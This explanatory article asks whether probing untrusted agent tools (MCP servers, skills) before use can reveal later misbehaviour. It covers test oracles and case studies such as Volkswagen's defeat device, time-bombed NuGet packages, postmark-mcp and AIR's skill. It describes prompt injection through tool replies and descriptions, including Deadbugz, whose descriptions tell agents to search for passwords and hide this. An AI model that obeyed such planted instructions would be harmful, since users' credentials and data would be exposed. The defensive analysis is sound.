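# Can probing an untrusted tool before use reveal whether it will misbehave later?

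## What does it mean to probe a tool before an agent uses it?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps by calling tools, which are programs or services that do things like look up a price, query a database, or send an email. A company that builds an agent and also writes its tools can mostly trust them to behave well. But agents now also call tools that strangers wrote and often run on their own computers. A common precaution is to try such a tool out first. Someone, or the agent itself, makes a few calls, checks what comes back, and puts the tool to work if nothing seems wrong. Each of these trial calls is a probe, made to learn how the tool behaves rather than to get useful work done.

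How much a probe can teach depends on what passes between an agent and a tool in the first place.

### How an agent finds and calls a tool

Many third-party tools reach agents through a shared message format called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which its official overview (2026) describes step by step. An MCP server is a program that offers tools in this format. A hypothetical server might convert currencies.

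The application that hosts the agent asks the server for a list of its tools. For each tool, the server returns a name (say, convert_currency), a description in ordinary language, and an input schema, a machine-readable list of the arguments the tool accepts. The converter accepts an amount, a source currency and a target currency. The application collects the entries from all its servers into one registry, which the model reads to see what it can do. When a user asks what a 100-dollar hotel bill comes to in euros, the model picks the converter based on its description and fills in the arguments, and the application sends the call to the server. The server acts on the call and returns a reply, perhaps "92.00 EUR", which the model treats as fact.

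The tool's author controls every piece of this except the arguments. Some authors also declare an output schema. Under the specification in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), their servers must then return structured results of that shape, which the application should check. This check catches a missing field but not a wrong number in the right field. Authors can also attach annotations, which are notes on how the tool behaves. The specification sensibly tells applications to distrust these unless they come from a trusted server, so they are little help to someone deciding whether to trust the server.

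A skill, by contrast, is a folder of files that the agent reads in stages. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file, a text file that starts with a name and description, followed by instructions for the agent. The folder may also contain scripts and reference documents. The agent reads every installed skill's name and description at startup, reads the instructions when a task seems to call for them, and opens the other files as needed. It can also run a script without reading it. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) gives the example of a PDF skill whose script extracts a form's fields without either the script or the PDF entering the model's context.

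A tester can read a skill's files because they are on the user's disk, and Anthropic advises doing so before using a skill from a less-trusted source. The tester can't do this with a stranger's remote server. But skills are harder to test with trial calls. An MCP tool comes with a list of inputs from which a tester can generate those calls, whereas a skill's instructions follow no fixed format and their effect depends on how the model interprets them. A checkpoint on MCP calls doesn't cover skills either, because, as 1Password's *From magic to malware* points out, a skill need not use MCP and its scripts can run entirely outside it.

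### What the tester can see

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MCPShield*, a proposed defence for agents that use MCP, break a single call into four parts: the tool's metadata *d* (name, description and schema), the arguments *x*, the visible return *y*, and the execution trajectory τ. The trajectory is the record of what the program really did, such as the files it changed and the services it contacted. The server turns the first pair into the second:

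⟨*d*, *x*⟩ → (*y*, τ)

The protocol delivers *y* to the agent's side. By default, τ stays where the program ran, and nobody learns of it unless someone there recorded it.

How much a tester can observe depends on where the server runs. A local server, such as the one the Claude Desktop application launches to give a model access to files, runs on the user's own machine. A tester can run it in a sandbox, an isolated and monitored environment that records the server's side effects, meaning everything it does besides returning an answer. A remote server runs on its operator's machines and typically serves many users at once. The tester sees only the replies it sends.

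Local tools are the easiest to observe, but they are also the best placed to read the user's private files, because they run with the same privileges as the application that launched them. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* therefore recommends sandboxing them and restricting their access to files and the network. Many local tools also depend on remote services. A currency converter installed locally, for example, still has to fetch exchange rates. A sandbox would record its connection to an outside service, but the tester would not learn what that service does with the request.

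Black-box testing means judging a tool only from its inputs and observable results, without reading its code. Those results can include τ for a local tool but are limited to *y* for a remote one, which makes remote tools harder to judge.

*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works in the narrow situation, checking whether a tool is still the one its users approved. The system generates probes from the input schema: boundary values, each permitted option, and calls with and without the optional fields. For the converter, that might mean an amount of zero, a very large amount, and every currency code on the list. It removes parts of the reply that vary harmlessly, such as timestamps, and compares the rest with replies recorded earlier from a trusted copy. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the system cannot detect side effects that never appear in a reply or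 behaviour that no probe triggers, and that the comparison is worthless if the trusted copy was already compromised when its replies were recorded.

A probe is a real call and can have real effects. A trial conversion is harmless, but a trial call to a payment tool may make a payment. MCPShield's probes use invented arguments and keep real user data out of the trial. This is prudent, but it means the trial lacks the data that a thief would want.

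### Three kinds of misbehaviour

Suppose the converter returns 29 euros for 100 dollars when the right figure is 92. The error is visible in the reply, provided the tester has some way to know the right figure. For many tools, knowing the right answer is a serious difficulty, called the oracle problem. Wrong answers can occur without malice, and most software produces some.

Now suppose the tool returns 92, correctly, but also sends a copy of the request to a company the user has never heard of. This hidden side effect violates a property that *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls Tool Integrity. A component has this property if it keeps to its declared interface and documented behaviour, without reading unrelated files, contacting unadvertised network addresses or running commands the job does not need. The paper's example of a violation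 is an image-generation skill with hidden code that reads the user's SSH key, a credential for logging in to other machines, and sends it to a remote server. If the replies are the same with and without the theft, no number of probes judged by replies alone will find it, so the tester needs some view of τ.

The remaining kind works through the agent. A model reads a tool's description and replies as text, and it may mistake some of that text for an instruction. For example, a converter might give the correct figure and add a sentence urging the agent to pay the bill through a particular exchange service. Qu and colleagues distinguish this from hidden side effects because it is caused by the agent failing to separate what its user asked from what it merely read. In their example, an agent summarising an email obeys a line in it about forwarding files. They also describe a subtler version with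 no instruction, in which an agent reviews a paper too generously because the paper contains a claim to be the best work in its field. They propose that adding text with no bearing on the right answer should not change an agent's decision.

A black-box tester can see steering text when it appears during the trial. But a tester who watches only the tool's side effects can miss it, because the tool may do nothing improper except return that text, and the agent then does the damage with its other tools.

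Qu and colleagues reviewed six defences designed for general-purpose agents and found that they mainly protect how an agent constructs its tool calls, on the assumption that the tool will then behave as its interface specifies. Trying the tool out is one way to test that assumption.

### Why later behaviour can differ

The formula above has only the metadata and the arguments going in. Real programs depend on more than that, so it helps to write the rest of it down:

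(*y*, τ) = *f*(*x*, *s*, *e*)

Here *f* is the tool's code, *x* the arguments, *s* whatever the tool has stored from earlier calls, and *e* its surroundings during the call: the date, the machine, the account making the request, and the data the tool fetches from elsewhere. A probe runs *f* on one combination of *x*, *s* and *e*. In a later call, any of these can be different, and so can the code itself.

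Probing can miss a fault if the tester never tries the input that triggers it. For example, a tester might try dollars, euros and pounds, and the agent might later ask for yen. If the tool treats yen as if it were divided into hundredths, its answer will be wrong by a factor of a hundred. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, two of the altered tools matched the original on every probe in the stored collection but still corrupted the calls that an agent made. Drawing more probes from that collection could not have caught them, so somebody would have had to think of different ones.

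**A tool's behavior can depend on state built up by earlier calls.** The converter fetches live rates for its first hundred calls of the day, then reaches the rate provider's limit and switches without notice to last year's table. Keeping state is normal. MCP has no sessions, and its specification suggests that a server that must remember something, such as a shopping basket, issue an identifier for the agent to pass back on later calls. Probing a tool three times with an empty basket gives poor evidence of how it will behave with a full one. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) reports a hostile case in which a text-formatting server changes the instructions it gives the agent after three tool calls.

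A tool may behave differently on a later date or in a different environment from the one in which it was tested. Suppose the tester checks the currency converter in December, and on 1 January a country on its list adopts the euro, but the tool keeps quoting the old currency. The condition under which a tool departs from its normal behaviour is its trigger, and a tool is a time bomb when someone has made its trigger a date or an elapsed time. The environment also includes who is calling the tool. The Model Context Protocol specification allows a server to offer different tools to callers with different permissions, so a tester's account and a customer's account can legitimately receive different lists of tools.

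**Changed code.** The operator installs a new version of the converter that lowers every result by half a per cent. If the tool is remote, the user doesn't install the update and may not notice it. MCP lets servers announce changes to their list of tools, but the application has to subscribe to these notices, and the Model Context Protocol overview warns that some may never arrive. More importantly, new code behind an old description doesn't trigger a notice, because the list hasn't changed. People call it a rug pull when a tool's description or behaviour changes for the worse after someone has approved it.

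A tool that passed a trial may misbehave later because its code has changed, or because it meets an untried input, an accumulated state or a new date. Only changed code alters the tool itself. In the other three cases, the program can be identical to the one that was tested, but the tester did not create the conditions that trigger the misbehavior. An assurance that nobody has changed the tool since the test therefore addresses only one of the four reasons. Fogel's text formatter, for example, counts its calls and can start issuing new instructions without any new code.

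Probing a tool gives less assurance than it seems to, because the tool's replies can change even when its version number doesn't. Chen and colleagues re-probed 16 published MCP servers over eleven weeks, holding their version numbers fixed, and 7 of the 59 tools stopped giving the replies recorded earlier. An outside observer may be unable to tell whether a reply changed because the code changed or because the environment it runs in did.

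To predict later misbehaviour from probing, a tester must find out whether the tool misbehaves under the conditions tried and whether those conditions represent later use. The first requires a way to judge the tool's replies and, for side effects, a way to observe them. The second depends on the tool and on how the agent will use it, including what the agent will request, in what order, on what day, and from which version. A tester who has checked forty dollar-to-euro conversions against a bank's published rates has a decent idea of whether the tool gives wrong answers under those conditions. But if the agent's user lives in Tokyo and is likely to need yen conversions, the tester still knows little about whether those checks represent later use.

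## Which tools have passed checks and misbehaved later?

Published records document at least five cases. The oldest and best investigated is Volkswagen's emissions software. In that case and two others (a set of sabotaged code libraries and the Deadbugz server), the same program that had looked fine later misbehaved. In the remaining two, something changed after the check: an email tool's developer released a bad update, and a skill sent agents to a web page that its authors later rewrote.

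The evidence is stronger for Volkswagen, which admitted what it had done and pleaded guilty, than for the other four cases. Most of the information about those four comes from security firms, and at least three of the firms advertised a product in the same report that described the case. One of the four was a demonstration staged by a security firm.

### Programs that carried the trigger from the start

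Before a car goes on sale in the United States, its maker must certify, with evidence from a laboratory test, that it meets the emission limits. In this black-box test, the car stands on rollers and runs through a fixed schedule of speeds while instruments measure its exhaust. The main American schedule lasts about 31 minutes and covers 11 miles. The schedule is public, so any laboratory can repeat the test and manufacturers know exactly what it will involve.

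A team at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure emissions from three diesel cars on the road. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) report in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* that over five routes in California, one car emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times. The third mostly kept to the limit, except on hills. None of the three showed a fault code. But the two worst cars both passed the official test schedule at a state laboratory. WVU Today (2015), the university's news service, later identified those two as Volkswagens.

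Even a road test could have cleared the second car if it had covered only flat stretches with the cruise control set to 120 kilometres an hour. The car's emissions dropped below the limit in those conditions, but they averaged six times the limit over a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State.

Regulators accused Volkswagen sixteen months after the university's report. According to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, the US Environmental Protection Agency alleged on 18 September 2015 that software in about 482,000 cars detected the official test and turned the emission controls fully on only during it. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The university's measurements had prompted the two agencies to investigate, and Volkswagen admitted to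 the software after they demanded an explanation.

In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues used an engine controller's code and technical documents to work out how it detected laboratory tests. If the temperatures and air pressure at start-up were within ordinary limits, the engine began in its clean mode. The software then compared the distance covered with the time elapsed, and checked the result against stored curves that followed the known official tests. Once the car had strayed outside every curve, the software ruled out a test and switched the engine to its dirtier mode. Later versions also checked the steering, because a car tested on rollers doesn't need to be steered.

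The software therefore only had to avoid classifying a test as a normal drive. The opposite error did Volkswagen little harm, because the car just ran clean for a while on a real trip that resembled a test. The more closely a trial matches the pattern the software expects of a trial, the less a tester can learn from it. Contag and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to discover such a device during the standard test. The documents were not much help to a casual reader either, since they labelled the test detector an "acoustic condition".

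Simpler methods than Volkswagen's software have also passed official tests. Contag and colleagues describe a Fiat model whose defeat device relied on a timer. They also report that from 1991 to 1995 General Motors sold Cadillacs that used a richer fuel mixture whenever the air conditioning was on, which pushed carbon monoxide emissions over the limit. Official tests at the time were run with the air conditioning off. General Motors had made the change to stop engines from stalling, so a gap between tested and real behaviour doesn't have to start as a plan to deceive.

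The harm from Volkswagen's software was large, though nobody can trace it to particular victims. Nitrogen oxides contribute to ozone and fine particles, which researchers have linked to asthma attacks and premature deaths. EPA eventually counted about 590,000 affected vehicles in the United States (*Learn About Volkswagen Violations*). In 2017 the company agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. A week after its first notice, the agency announced that it would screen for such devices from then on in its oversight of manufacturers.

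Volkswagen revised the detector over the years, but each affected car could pass an emissions test in the morning and pollute in the afternoon while running the same code. Contag and colleagues found possible defeat devices in 406 of the 926 versions of controller software they examined.

In the next case, the misbehavior depends on a date rather than on recognizing a test. *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads* (Pandya, 2025), written for the security firm Socket, reports deliberate sabotage in nine packages on NuGet, a public registry from which programmers who use Microsoft's .NET platform download ready-made code. These are ordinary software libraries unrelated to agents, but a program that an agent calls may well be built from such libraries.

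Most of the nine libraries help a program work with a database, and they do this properly. The sabotage takes up about 20 lines among thousands. After a set date, each database query has roughly a 20 per cent chance of shutting down the application. The date is 8 August 2027 in one version and 29 November 2028 in the others, so as of December 2026 the sabotage code has not been triggered. A tester who ran even a million queries at any time since the libraries were published in 2023 and 2024 would have seen only correct results.

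Pandya argues that the randomness disguises the attack as random crashes. That may slow down a later investigation, but it would hardly have hidden the attack from a tester. With a 20 per cent chance of a crash on each query, the chance of getting through *n* queries unharmed is 0.8 to the power *n*, or about 11 per cent for ten queries and 1 per cent for twenty. The libraries can pass a trial because of the attack's trigger date.

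One package, Sharp7Extend, is for programs that control industrial machinery and contains two forms of sabotage. The first shuts the program down at random, as the database version does, but it begins at once and stops in June 2028. The second begins between 30 and 90 minutes after the program is launched. From then on, about 80 per cent of the commands that should write a value to the machine do nothing, while the library reports success. Because these replies look normal, a tester would have to let the program run for 90 minutes and then read the values back from the machine. The delay starts again with each launch, so a tester who restarts the program for every trial would never get past it.

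Pandya writes that developers who test Sharp7Extend find it working as expected. This is hard to reconcile with a 20 per cent chance of a crash at each affected operation. Pandya estimates that in factory use a crash would come after about 30 seconds. The crashes would also tend to restart the program before the silent failures could begin. One possible explanation is that many programs use only part of the library. Still, a short trial could well have produced a crash, and the tester would then have had to decide whether it was sabotage or an ordinary bug.

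Socket's researchers found all this by reading code, with help from the company's scanner. The nine packages had 9,488 downloads in total, but that count doesn't measure installations in working factories or shops, and Pandya names no victim. The packages were still online when Socket published its report, but SC Media's *Time-delayed malware spread by nefarious NuGet packages* reports that they have since been removed.

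Deadbugz, the text-formatting server from the previous section, is an example of the same pattern in agent tools. Its two tools, one for formatting text and one for summarising it, both work as described. But after the third call, the server returns descriptions that instruct the agent to look for passwords and access keys on the user's machine and not to mention it.

A tester who made one or two calls would have seen an ordinary, working text utility. More calls alone might not have revealed the change, because it appears in the descriptions rather than in the formatted text, and the tester had to request the descriptions again after making the calls. The server also counts each client's calls separately, so three testers who each make two calls learn no more than one tester who makes two.

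The trick was easy to see, though, for someone who did look again. Fogel, writing for the firm Pillar Security, triggered the change in behavior using only harmless text requests. The result matched the source code published by the server's author, which had contained the three-call condition all along. Outsiders can't inspect the copy that runs on a remote machine, so that match is the basis for counting Deadbugz among the programs whose code did not change.

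The server's author tried to spread it through GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Within 74 minutes on 10 August 2026, one account submitted 23 pull requests, or proposed code changes, to unrelated projects. Most would have added the server to the list of tools that a project's agents use. When Fogel reviewed them, 19 were closed, four were still open, and no project had merged any through GitHub. A project could have copied in the change another way, or a user could have connected to the server directly, but Fogel reports no victims. Fogel reports that the server sent the new instructions, but not that any agent obeyed them.

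### Tools that changed after the check

In September 2025 a developer uploaded an MCP server called postmark-mcp to npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. It let an agent send email through Postmark, a commercial mail service. It imitated Postmark's own tool, and the company has said it was not involved. The first fifteen versions worked as they should. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that blind-copied every outgoing email to an address the developer controlled.

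This is a rug pull in its simplest form. The earlier versions were good email tools, so testing them would not have revealed a problem. Checking the bad version's replies would also have missed the theft, because the email still reached its recipient, who can't see blind copies, and the agent still received confirmation that it had been sent. A sandbox that listed the tool's network connections might also have missed it, since the tool passed the extra address to Postmark's service with the rest of the email, and Postmark delivered the copy. Someone had to look inside the request or read the mail account's log to notice the theft.

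Koi, the security firm that found the line, says its monitoring system flagged the new version because the package's behaviour had changed. The firm sells that system, and the claim that it caught the change at once comes only from the firm. But Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* confirms the finding itself. It compares the last good version with a later bad one and finds that the blind copy is the only notable difference.

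Koi's account is less reliable on how long the tool had been trustworthy. It describes a package that had become part of developers' daily routine, and it warns of tools that stay legitimate for months before they misbehave. But The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September. The fifteen good versions came out over about two days, so their number mostly reflects frequent uploads rather than a long period of good conduct.

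The extent of the harm is also uncertain. Koi estimated that the developer was receiving 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It started from 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that a fifth were in active use, counted each of those as an organisation, and guessed that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total, including the harmless versions. Some people's private emails were probably exposed, but no source names or counts those people. The developer deleted the package after Koi got in touch, and it was gone from npm by 25 September. Copies already installed kept working and kept blind-copying emails to the developer.

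A tool can also start misbehaving without being updated. In June 2026 the security firm AIR published an experiment with a skill it had written for the purpose. The skill was for building a web page for the user's brand with Stitch, a Google design tool. To set up Stitch, the agent had to follow the documentation at a link. The link looked like Google's but led to a site AIR owned, which at first redirected visitors to the real documentation.

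According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR then submitted the skill to a popular collection on GitHub, whose maintainers accepted it after a few days, and bought an Instagram advertisement aimed at marketers and designers. The skill passed every scanner that AIR tried. Once people had installed it, AIR replaced the page behind the link with instructions for agents to download and run a script. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else.

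The skill's files contained nothing malicious for a reviewer to find. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) examined the main file, which was still online three months later, and concluded that an honest author could have written every instruction in it. The only problem Hoppe found was that the link pointed to the wrong owner, which a careful reviewer could have caught on the first day by checking who ran the site. A trial run before the switch would have missed this because the link still led to Google's real instructions.

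The linked page is part of what the previous section called the skill's surroundings, like a currency converter's exchange rates. But the agent followed this page as instructions, whereas it would use exchange rates as data. Whoever controlled the page could therefore change what the skill did as thoroughly as an update could, without changing the files that people had reviewed.

AIR says that the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts, and that it could have taken full control of all of them. Nobody has confirmed this, and AIR was launching its own managed marketplace for skills at the time. The evidence for the method doesn't depend on the number of agents. Hoppe traced the submission and its review on GitHub, and The Hacker News notes that other researchers have independently demonstrated the same blind spot. The known harm is that AIR collected some email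 addresses. The public learned of the switch from AIR's announcement, and neither account mentions a user or scanner that noticed it first.

### What it took to find them

No published account of these cases credits the discovery to an ordinary trial before use. A better trial would have caught Deadbugz with a few more calls and a second look at the descriptions. To catch Sharp7Extend, a tester would have needed an afternoon and a way to read values back from the machine. The problem with Volkswagen's cars showed up as soon as someone measured them in ordinary traffic.

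A tester might have caught the dated NuGet libraries by setting a sandbox's clock forward, because the libraries take the date from the machine they run on. With the clock set to 2029, twenty queries would have had about a 99 per cent chance of causing a crash. But the tester would first have had to suspect a date trigger, and then set the clock far enough ahead. A clock set to the end of 2027 would have exposed one version, while the others would have passed. The method also fails for a remote tool, because the operator controls its clock.

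No trial of postmark-mcp's first fifteen versions could have revealed the email theft, however many or well-chosen the calls, because the misbehaviour did not exist yet. The same is true of AIR's skill before the switch. Checking who was behind each tool might have helped at that stage, because from the start the package did not come from Postmark and the link did not lead to Google.

These cases don't show how common such tools are. People found them because outsiders could examine more than the tools' replies. Anyone can measure a car's exhaust, npm and NuGet let people download the code they host, and Deadbugz's source code was already public. Investigators would have no such access to a remote server with private code that quietly copied its users' data, so it would be much less likely to appear in a table like the one below.

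| Case | Condition that separated good from bad behaviour | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Whether the drive matched an official test (same program) | Measurements on the road |
| NuGet database libraries | A calendar date (same program) | Reading the code |
| Sharp7Extend (NuGet) | For the silent failures, time since launch (same program) | Reading the code |
| Deadbugz | Number of earlier calls (same program) | Harmless calls, matched with the published source |
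| postmark-mcp | A new version | Automated monitoring of new versions |
| AIR's test skill | A rewritten web page outside the skill | AIR's own announcement |

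## How can a tester tell that a tool's answer is wrong?

The engineers who measured Volkswagen's cars could tell that the nitrogen oxide readings were too high because the law set a limit. A tester who asks a currency converter to change 100 dollars into euros and gets 92 has nothing to compare the answer with unless they find the exchange rate somewhere else.

Testers call any means of deciding whether a result is right an oracle, hence the name "oracle problem". In the hardest cases, which the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described in 1982, a program is non-testable because people wrote it to find an answer they didn't have. Many agent tools are like this, such as one that estimates what a house will sell for. The converter is easier to check because exchange rates are public, but a tester who looks up forty rates by hand repeats the tool's work each time.

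Software can generate thousands of test inputs, but each answer still has to be checked. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues of research up to 2012, found that automating the checks had received much less attention than automating the inputs.

### Where a verdict can come from

The best way to tell that a tool's answer is wrong is to compare it with a specification, a statement of what the program should do that is precise enough for a computer to check. For example, adding an item to a stack and then removing the top item should give back the original stack, unless the stack was full. A tester can run both operations and compare the result with the original stack. Of the 694 publications that Barr and colleagues collected, 317 concern this kind of check, called a specified oracle. Strangers' tools rarely come with a full specification, though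 an output schema is a small part of one.

Without a specification, a tester can derive an expected answer from something else, such as an earlier version of the program. *Production Monitoring to Improve Test Suites* (Tiwari, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes Pankti, a system that records what a program does in use and turns the recordings into tests. One of its targets was a function in a PDF library that looks up the name of a font. Seven existing tests ran this function, but none checked its answer, so they would all have passed even if it had returned the letter A every time.

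Pankti's tests check a program's answer against what it returned during the recording. They will catch a font name that changes in the next version, but if the recorded name was wrong, they will pass the faulty program and fail a corrected one. ProbeID, the system from the first section that compares a tool's replies with recorded ones, has the same limitation.

A crash is the standard example of a result that is wrong almost regardless of what the program is for. An oracle that checks only for such failures is called implicit, and it is practical to use widely because it needs no knowledge of the program's purpose. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta, 2025) reports that in 2017 Meta deployed a testing system based on an implicit oracle, and that the approach remains widespread in the company. An implicit oracle would detect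 the NuGet libraries shutting programs down after their trigger dates, but it would miss an answer of 29 euros for 100 dollars, because that is a well-formed number that arrives on time.

That leaves human judgement, which is slow and can be unreliable. Barr and colleagues cite a study of Daikon, a program that monitors other software as it runs and lists statements that held every time. If a currency converter handled only dollars, pounds and euros while Daikon monitored it, Daikon might list "the result is never more than twice the amount", which is false for yen. People who checked Daikon's lists for a set of Java programs misclassified half of the incorrect statements. People do better with familiar-looking inputs. In another study the survey describes, they judged test results faster and more accurately when the text in the tests resembled real language. But strange inputs are often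 the ones that expose unusual faults.

An oracle can go wrong in two ways, which *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls the miss (accepting a wrong result) and the false alarm (rejecting a right one). Barr and colleagues define the corresponding virtues formally. Let *D*(*a*) mean that the oracle accepts test result *a*, and *G*(*a*) that *a* really is right:

sound: *D*(*a*) ⇒ *G*(*a*)

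complete: *G*(*a*) ⇒ *D*(*a*)

An oracle, meaning a check for whether an answer is wrong, is sound if it catches every wrong answer and complete if it never flags a correct one. In general, no oracle is both, so a tester has to know whether a given check tends to miss wrong answers, flag correct ones, or both.

### Comparing the converter with another, and with itself

A tester with no full oracle can still use partial ones, which can check only some aspects of a reply. The most obvious is a second converter. In differential testing, the tester sends both programs the same input and compares the replies. The programs should come from separate teams, or they may share a mistake. A difference doesn't show which program is wrong, though with three or more the tester can take a majority vote. Converters that work correctly often disagree slightly because they fetched their rates at different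 times, so the tester has to allow some tolerance, say 1 per cent.

Metamorphic testing needs only the one tool. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, then compares the two replies. Converting twice the amount should give twice the result:

*f*(2*x*) = 2*f*(*x*)

Even a doubling test must allow for rounding. At a rate of 0.92, five cents convert to 0.046 euros, which the tool rounds to 0.05, and ten cents convert to 0.092, which it rounds to 0.09. Double the first answer is 0.10, so a converter that works correctly fails a strict test by a cent.

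A tester can also convert 100 dollars into euros and then convert the euros back into dollars. *Retromorphic Testing* (Yu and Guo, 2023) describes the general form of this round trip, in which one program reverses what another has done.

The table below applies all three checks to four faulty converters. The right answer for 100 dollars is 92 euros in each case.

| Fault | Reply for 100 dollars | Second converter (1% tolerance) | Doubling | There and back |
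|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values the dollar at 0.29 euros in both directions | 29.00 | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Takes one unit of currency off every result | 91.00 | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Cuts every result by half a per cent | 91.54 | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Uses an old rate from a source that the second converter shares | 88.00 | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The doubling check misses the wrong rate of 0.29 because 200 dollars come to 58 euros, which is twice 29. The same happens with any fixed rate *r*, right or wrong, since *r* × 2*x* is always twice *r* × *x*. The round trip misses it too, because the tool divides by the same wrong number on the way back. But the round trip catches the half-per-cent cut, which falls within the tolerance allowed when comparing against the second converter. The tool takes its cut in each direction, so the tester gets 99 dollars back instead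 of 100.

The second fault is easier to catch with small amounts. One euro is just over 1 per cent of 92 euros, but only about a tenth of a per cent of the result when converting 1,000 dollars, so comparing the answer with the second converter's would no longer reveal the fault.

A relation like doubling checks a tool's answers against one another but not against the outside world. A tester could add more relations, such as requiring that converting dollars to yen by way of euros give the same result as converting them directly. But a tool that stores one value for each currency and divides one by another will satisfy this relation however wrong the values are. The tester therefore needs some outside information, though a little can be enough to check many answers. Thirty currencies make 870 possible conversions. A tester who looks up 29 published rates, one between the dollar and each other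 currency, can use the relations to calculate the expected rates for the other 841.

The choice of relation matters as well. Yu and Guo give the example of a program for the Fourier transform, a calculation that breaks a signal down into frequencies, with a 1 mistyped where the formula has a 2. They test it with the valid relation that adding a constant to the first number in the signal should raise every number in the output by the same constant. The faulty program passes because the formula multiplies the first number by exactly 1 with or without the mistake, so the relation tests only the part of the calculation that the mistake doesn't affect. Comparing the program with another implementation exposes the fault, and so does the round trip, which turns the signal 1, 0, 1, 0 into 0.75, 0.68, 0.5, 0.32.

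Barr and colleagues consider discovering such relations automatically the biggest challenge in metamorphic testing. They add that people usually find them by reading the program's code, which a black-box tester can't do. A tester who knows the subject can sometimes find relations without the code, and they needn't involve arithmetic. Researchers have tested Google and Yahoo on the principle that a search for pages matching either of two terms should return at least as many pages as a search for one of them. A tester could try the same with an agent's flight-search tool, which shouldn't find more flights when the search is limited to non-stop ones.

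### Checking each answer when it is needed

A tester who uses these checks only in a trial still has to assume that later answers will resemble the trial answers. In the late 1980s Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed an alternative, the program checker, which checks each answer when someone wants to use it.

A tester can check a tool's answer most easily when the answer is hard to find but easy to verify. If a tool reports that 8,633 is 89 times 97, the tester can check this with one multiplication. If it solves an equation, the tester can put the solution back into the equation. Asking the tool again is a poor check, because a faulty program will usually make the same mistake twice.

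Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, give Blum's definition. Take a program *P* that is supposed to solve some problem, an input *I*, and a number *k* that sets how sure the user wants to be. The checker can call *P* as often as it needs to, and it can make random choices. It must meet two conditions:

- If *P* is right on every input, the checker answers "correct" with probability at least 1 − 1/2^*k*.
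- If *P* is wrong on *I*, the checker answers "buggy" with probability at least 1 − 1/2^*k*.

With *k* set to 20, the checker accepts a wrong answer less than once in a million times. The definition lets the checker give either verdict if *P* is right on *I* but wrong on some other input.

Kompella and Adleman also require a useful checker to run much faster than any program that solves the problem, not counting its calls to *P*. Otherwise the checker could solve the problem itself, and the user might as well run it instead of *P*.

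Their own checker is for modular exponentiation, which means raising *a* to the power *b* and taking the remainder after division by *m*. RSA encryption depends on this calculation. The checker uses a rule from school algebra:

*a*^*b* × *a*^*f* = *a*^(*b*+*f*)

Suppose a program reports that 3^5 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7. The checker picks another exponent at random, say 2, and asks the program for 3^2 and 3^7. The program answers 2 and 3, both correctly. But 4 × 2 is 8, which leaves a remainder of 1 rather than 3, so something is wrong. (The right answer for 3^5 was 5, and 5 × 2 does leave 3.)

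This rule has the same weakness as the doubling test. A program that always used 2 as its base instead of 3 would satisfy it, because 2^5 × 2^2 = 2^7. The checker therefore starts from two known values, *a*^0 = 1 and *a*^1 = *a*, which serve the same purpose as the published exchange rates in the previous example. It then works up from small exponents to large ones, using the answers it has tested to test the next range.

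The checker saves a lot of work on numbers of the size cryptographers use. For an exponent 2,048 binary digits long, the fastest method Kompella and Adleman knew of takes a number of multiplications proportional to 2,048, while the checker's own work is proportional to about 11. But the checker has larger constant factors, and it must also wait for the program to answer its extra calls.

Checking each answer avoids the need to predict how a tool will behave. The check applies to the actual input when the tool is used, so the user doesn't need to know whether the trial resembled later use. If a time bomb starts corrupting a tool's answers in 2028, those answers will start failing the check in 2028. The same checker also works on a new version of the tool, because it works for every program that solves the same problem. Formal verification establishes before a program runs that it is right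 on all inputs, as a research-grant summary on Grantome explains. A checker offers only a probabilistic guarantee about one input, but that may be enough for an agent about to use one answer. Wasserman and Blum, in *Software reliability via run-time result-checking*, argued for building checkers into ordinary software, and proposed preparing the checkers' random numbers in advance for systems that must respond in real time.

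This can help an agent only to a point. Blum's definition treats the program as a fixed function, so its guarantee doesn't cover a tool whose answers change as calls accumulate. A checker that keeps calling such a tool could get misleading replies. Multiplying 89 by 97 avoids this problem because the user does the multiplication without the tool. When a check fails, the agent knows not to use the answer but still doesn't have a right one. Many agent tools also look facts up rather than compute them, and an agent can't find out what the euro traded at this morning by doing arithmetic on the converter's reply.

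### What replies and descriptions leave out

Even a perfect oracle for replies would have accepted postmark-mcp, because the blind copies it sent did not change its replies. To catch such side effects, the tester has to observe more than the replies. Barr and colleagues' definition of a test observation can include database contents, running time and power consumption. A sandbox can let the tester observe a local tool's side effects, but the tester then needs an oracle to judge them too. For example, a currency converter has to contact an outside service for its rates, but the same connection would be suspicious from a text formatter.

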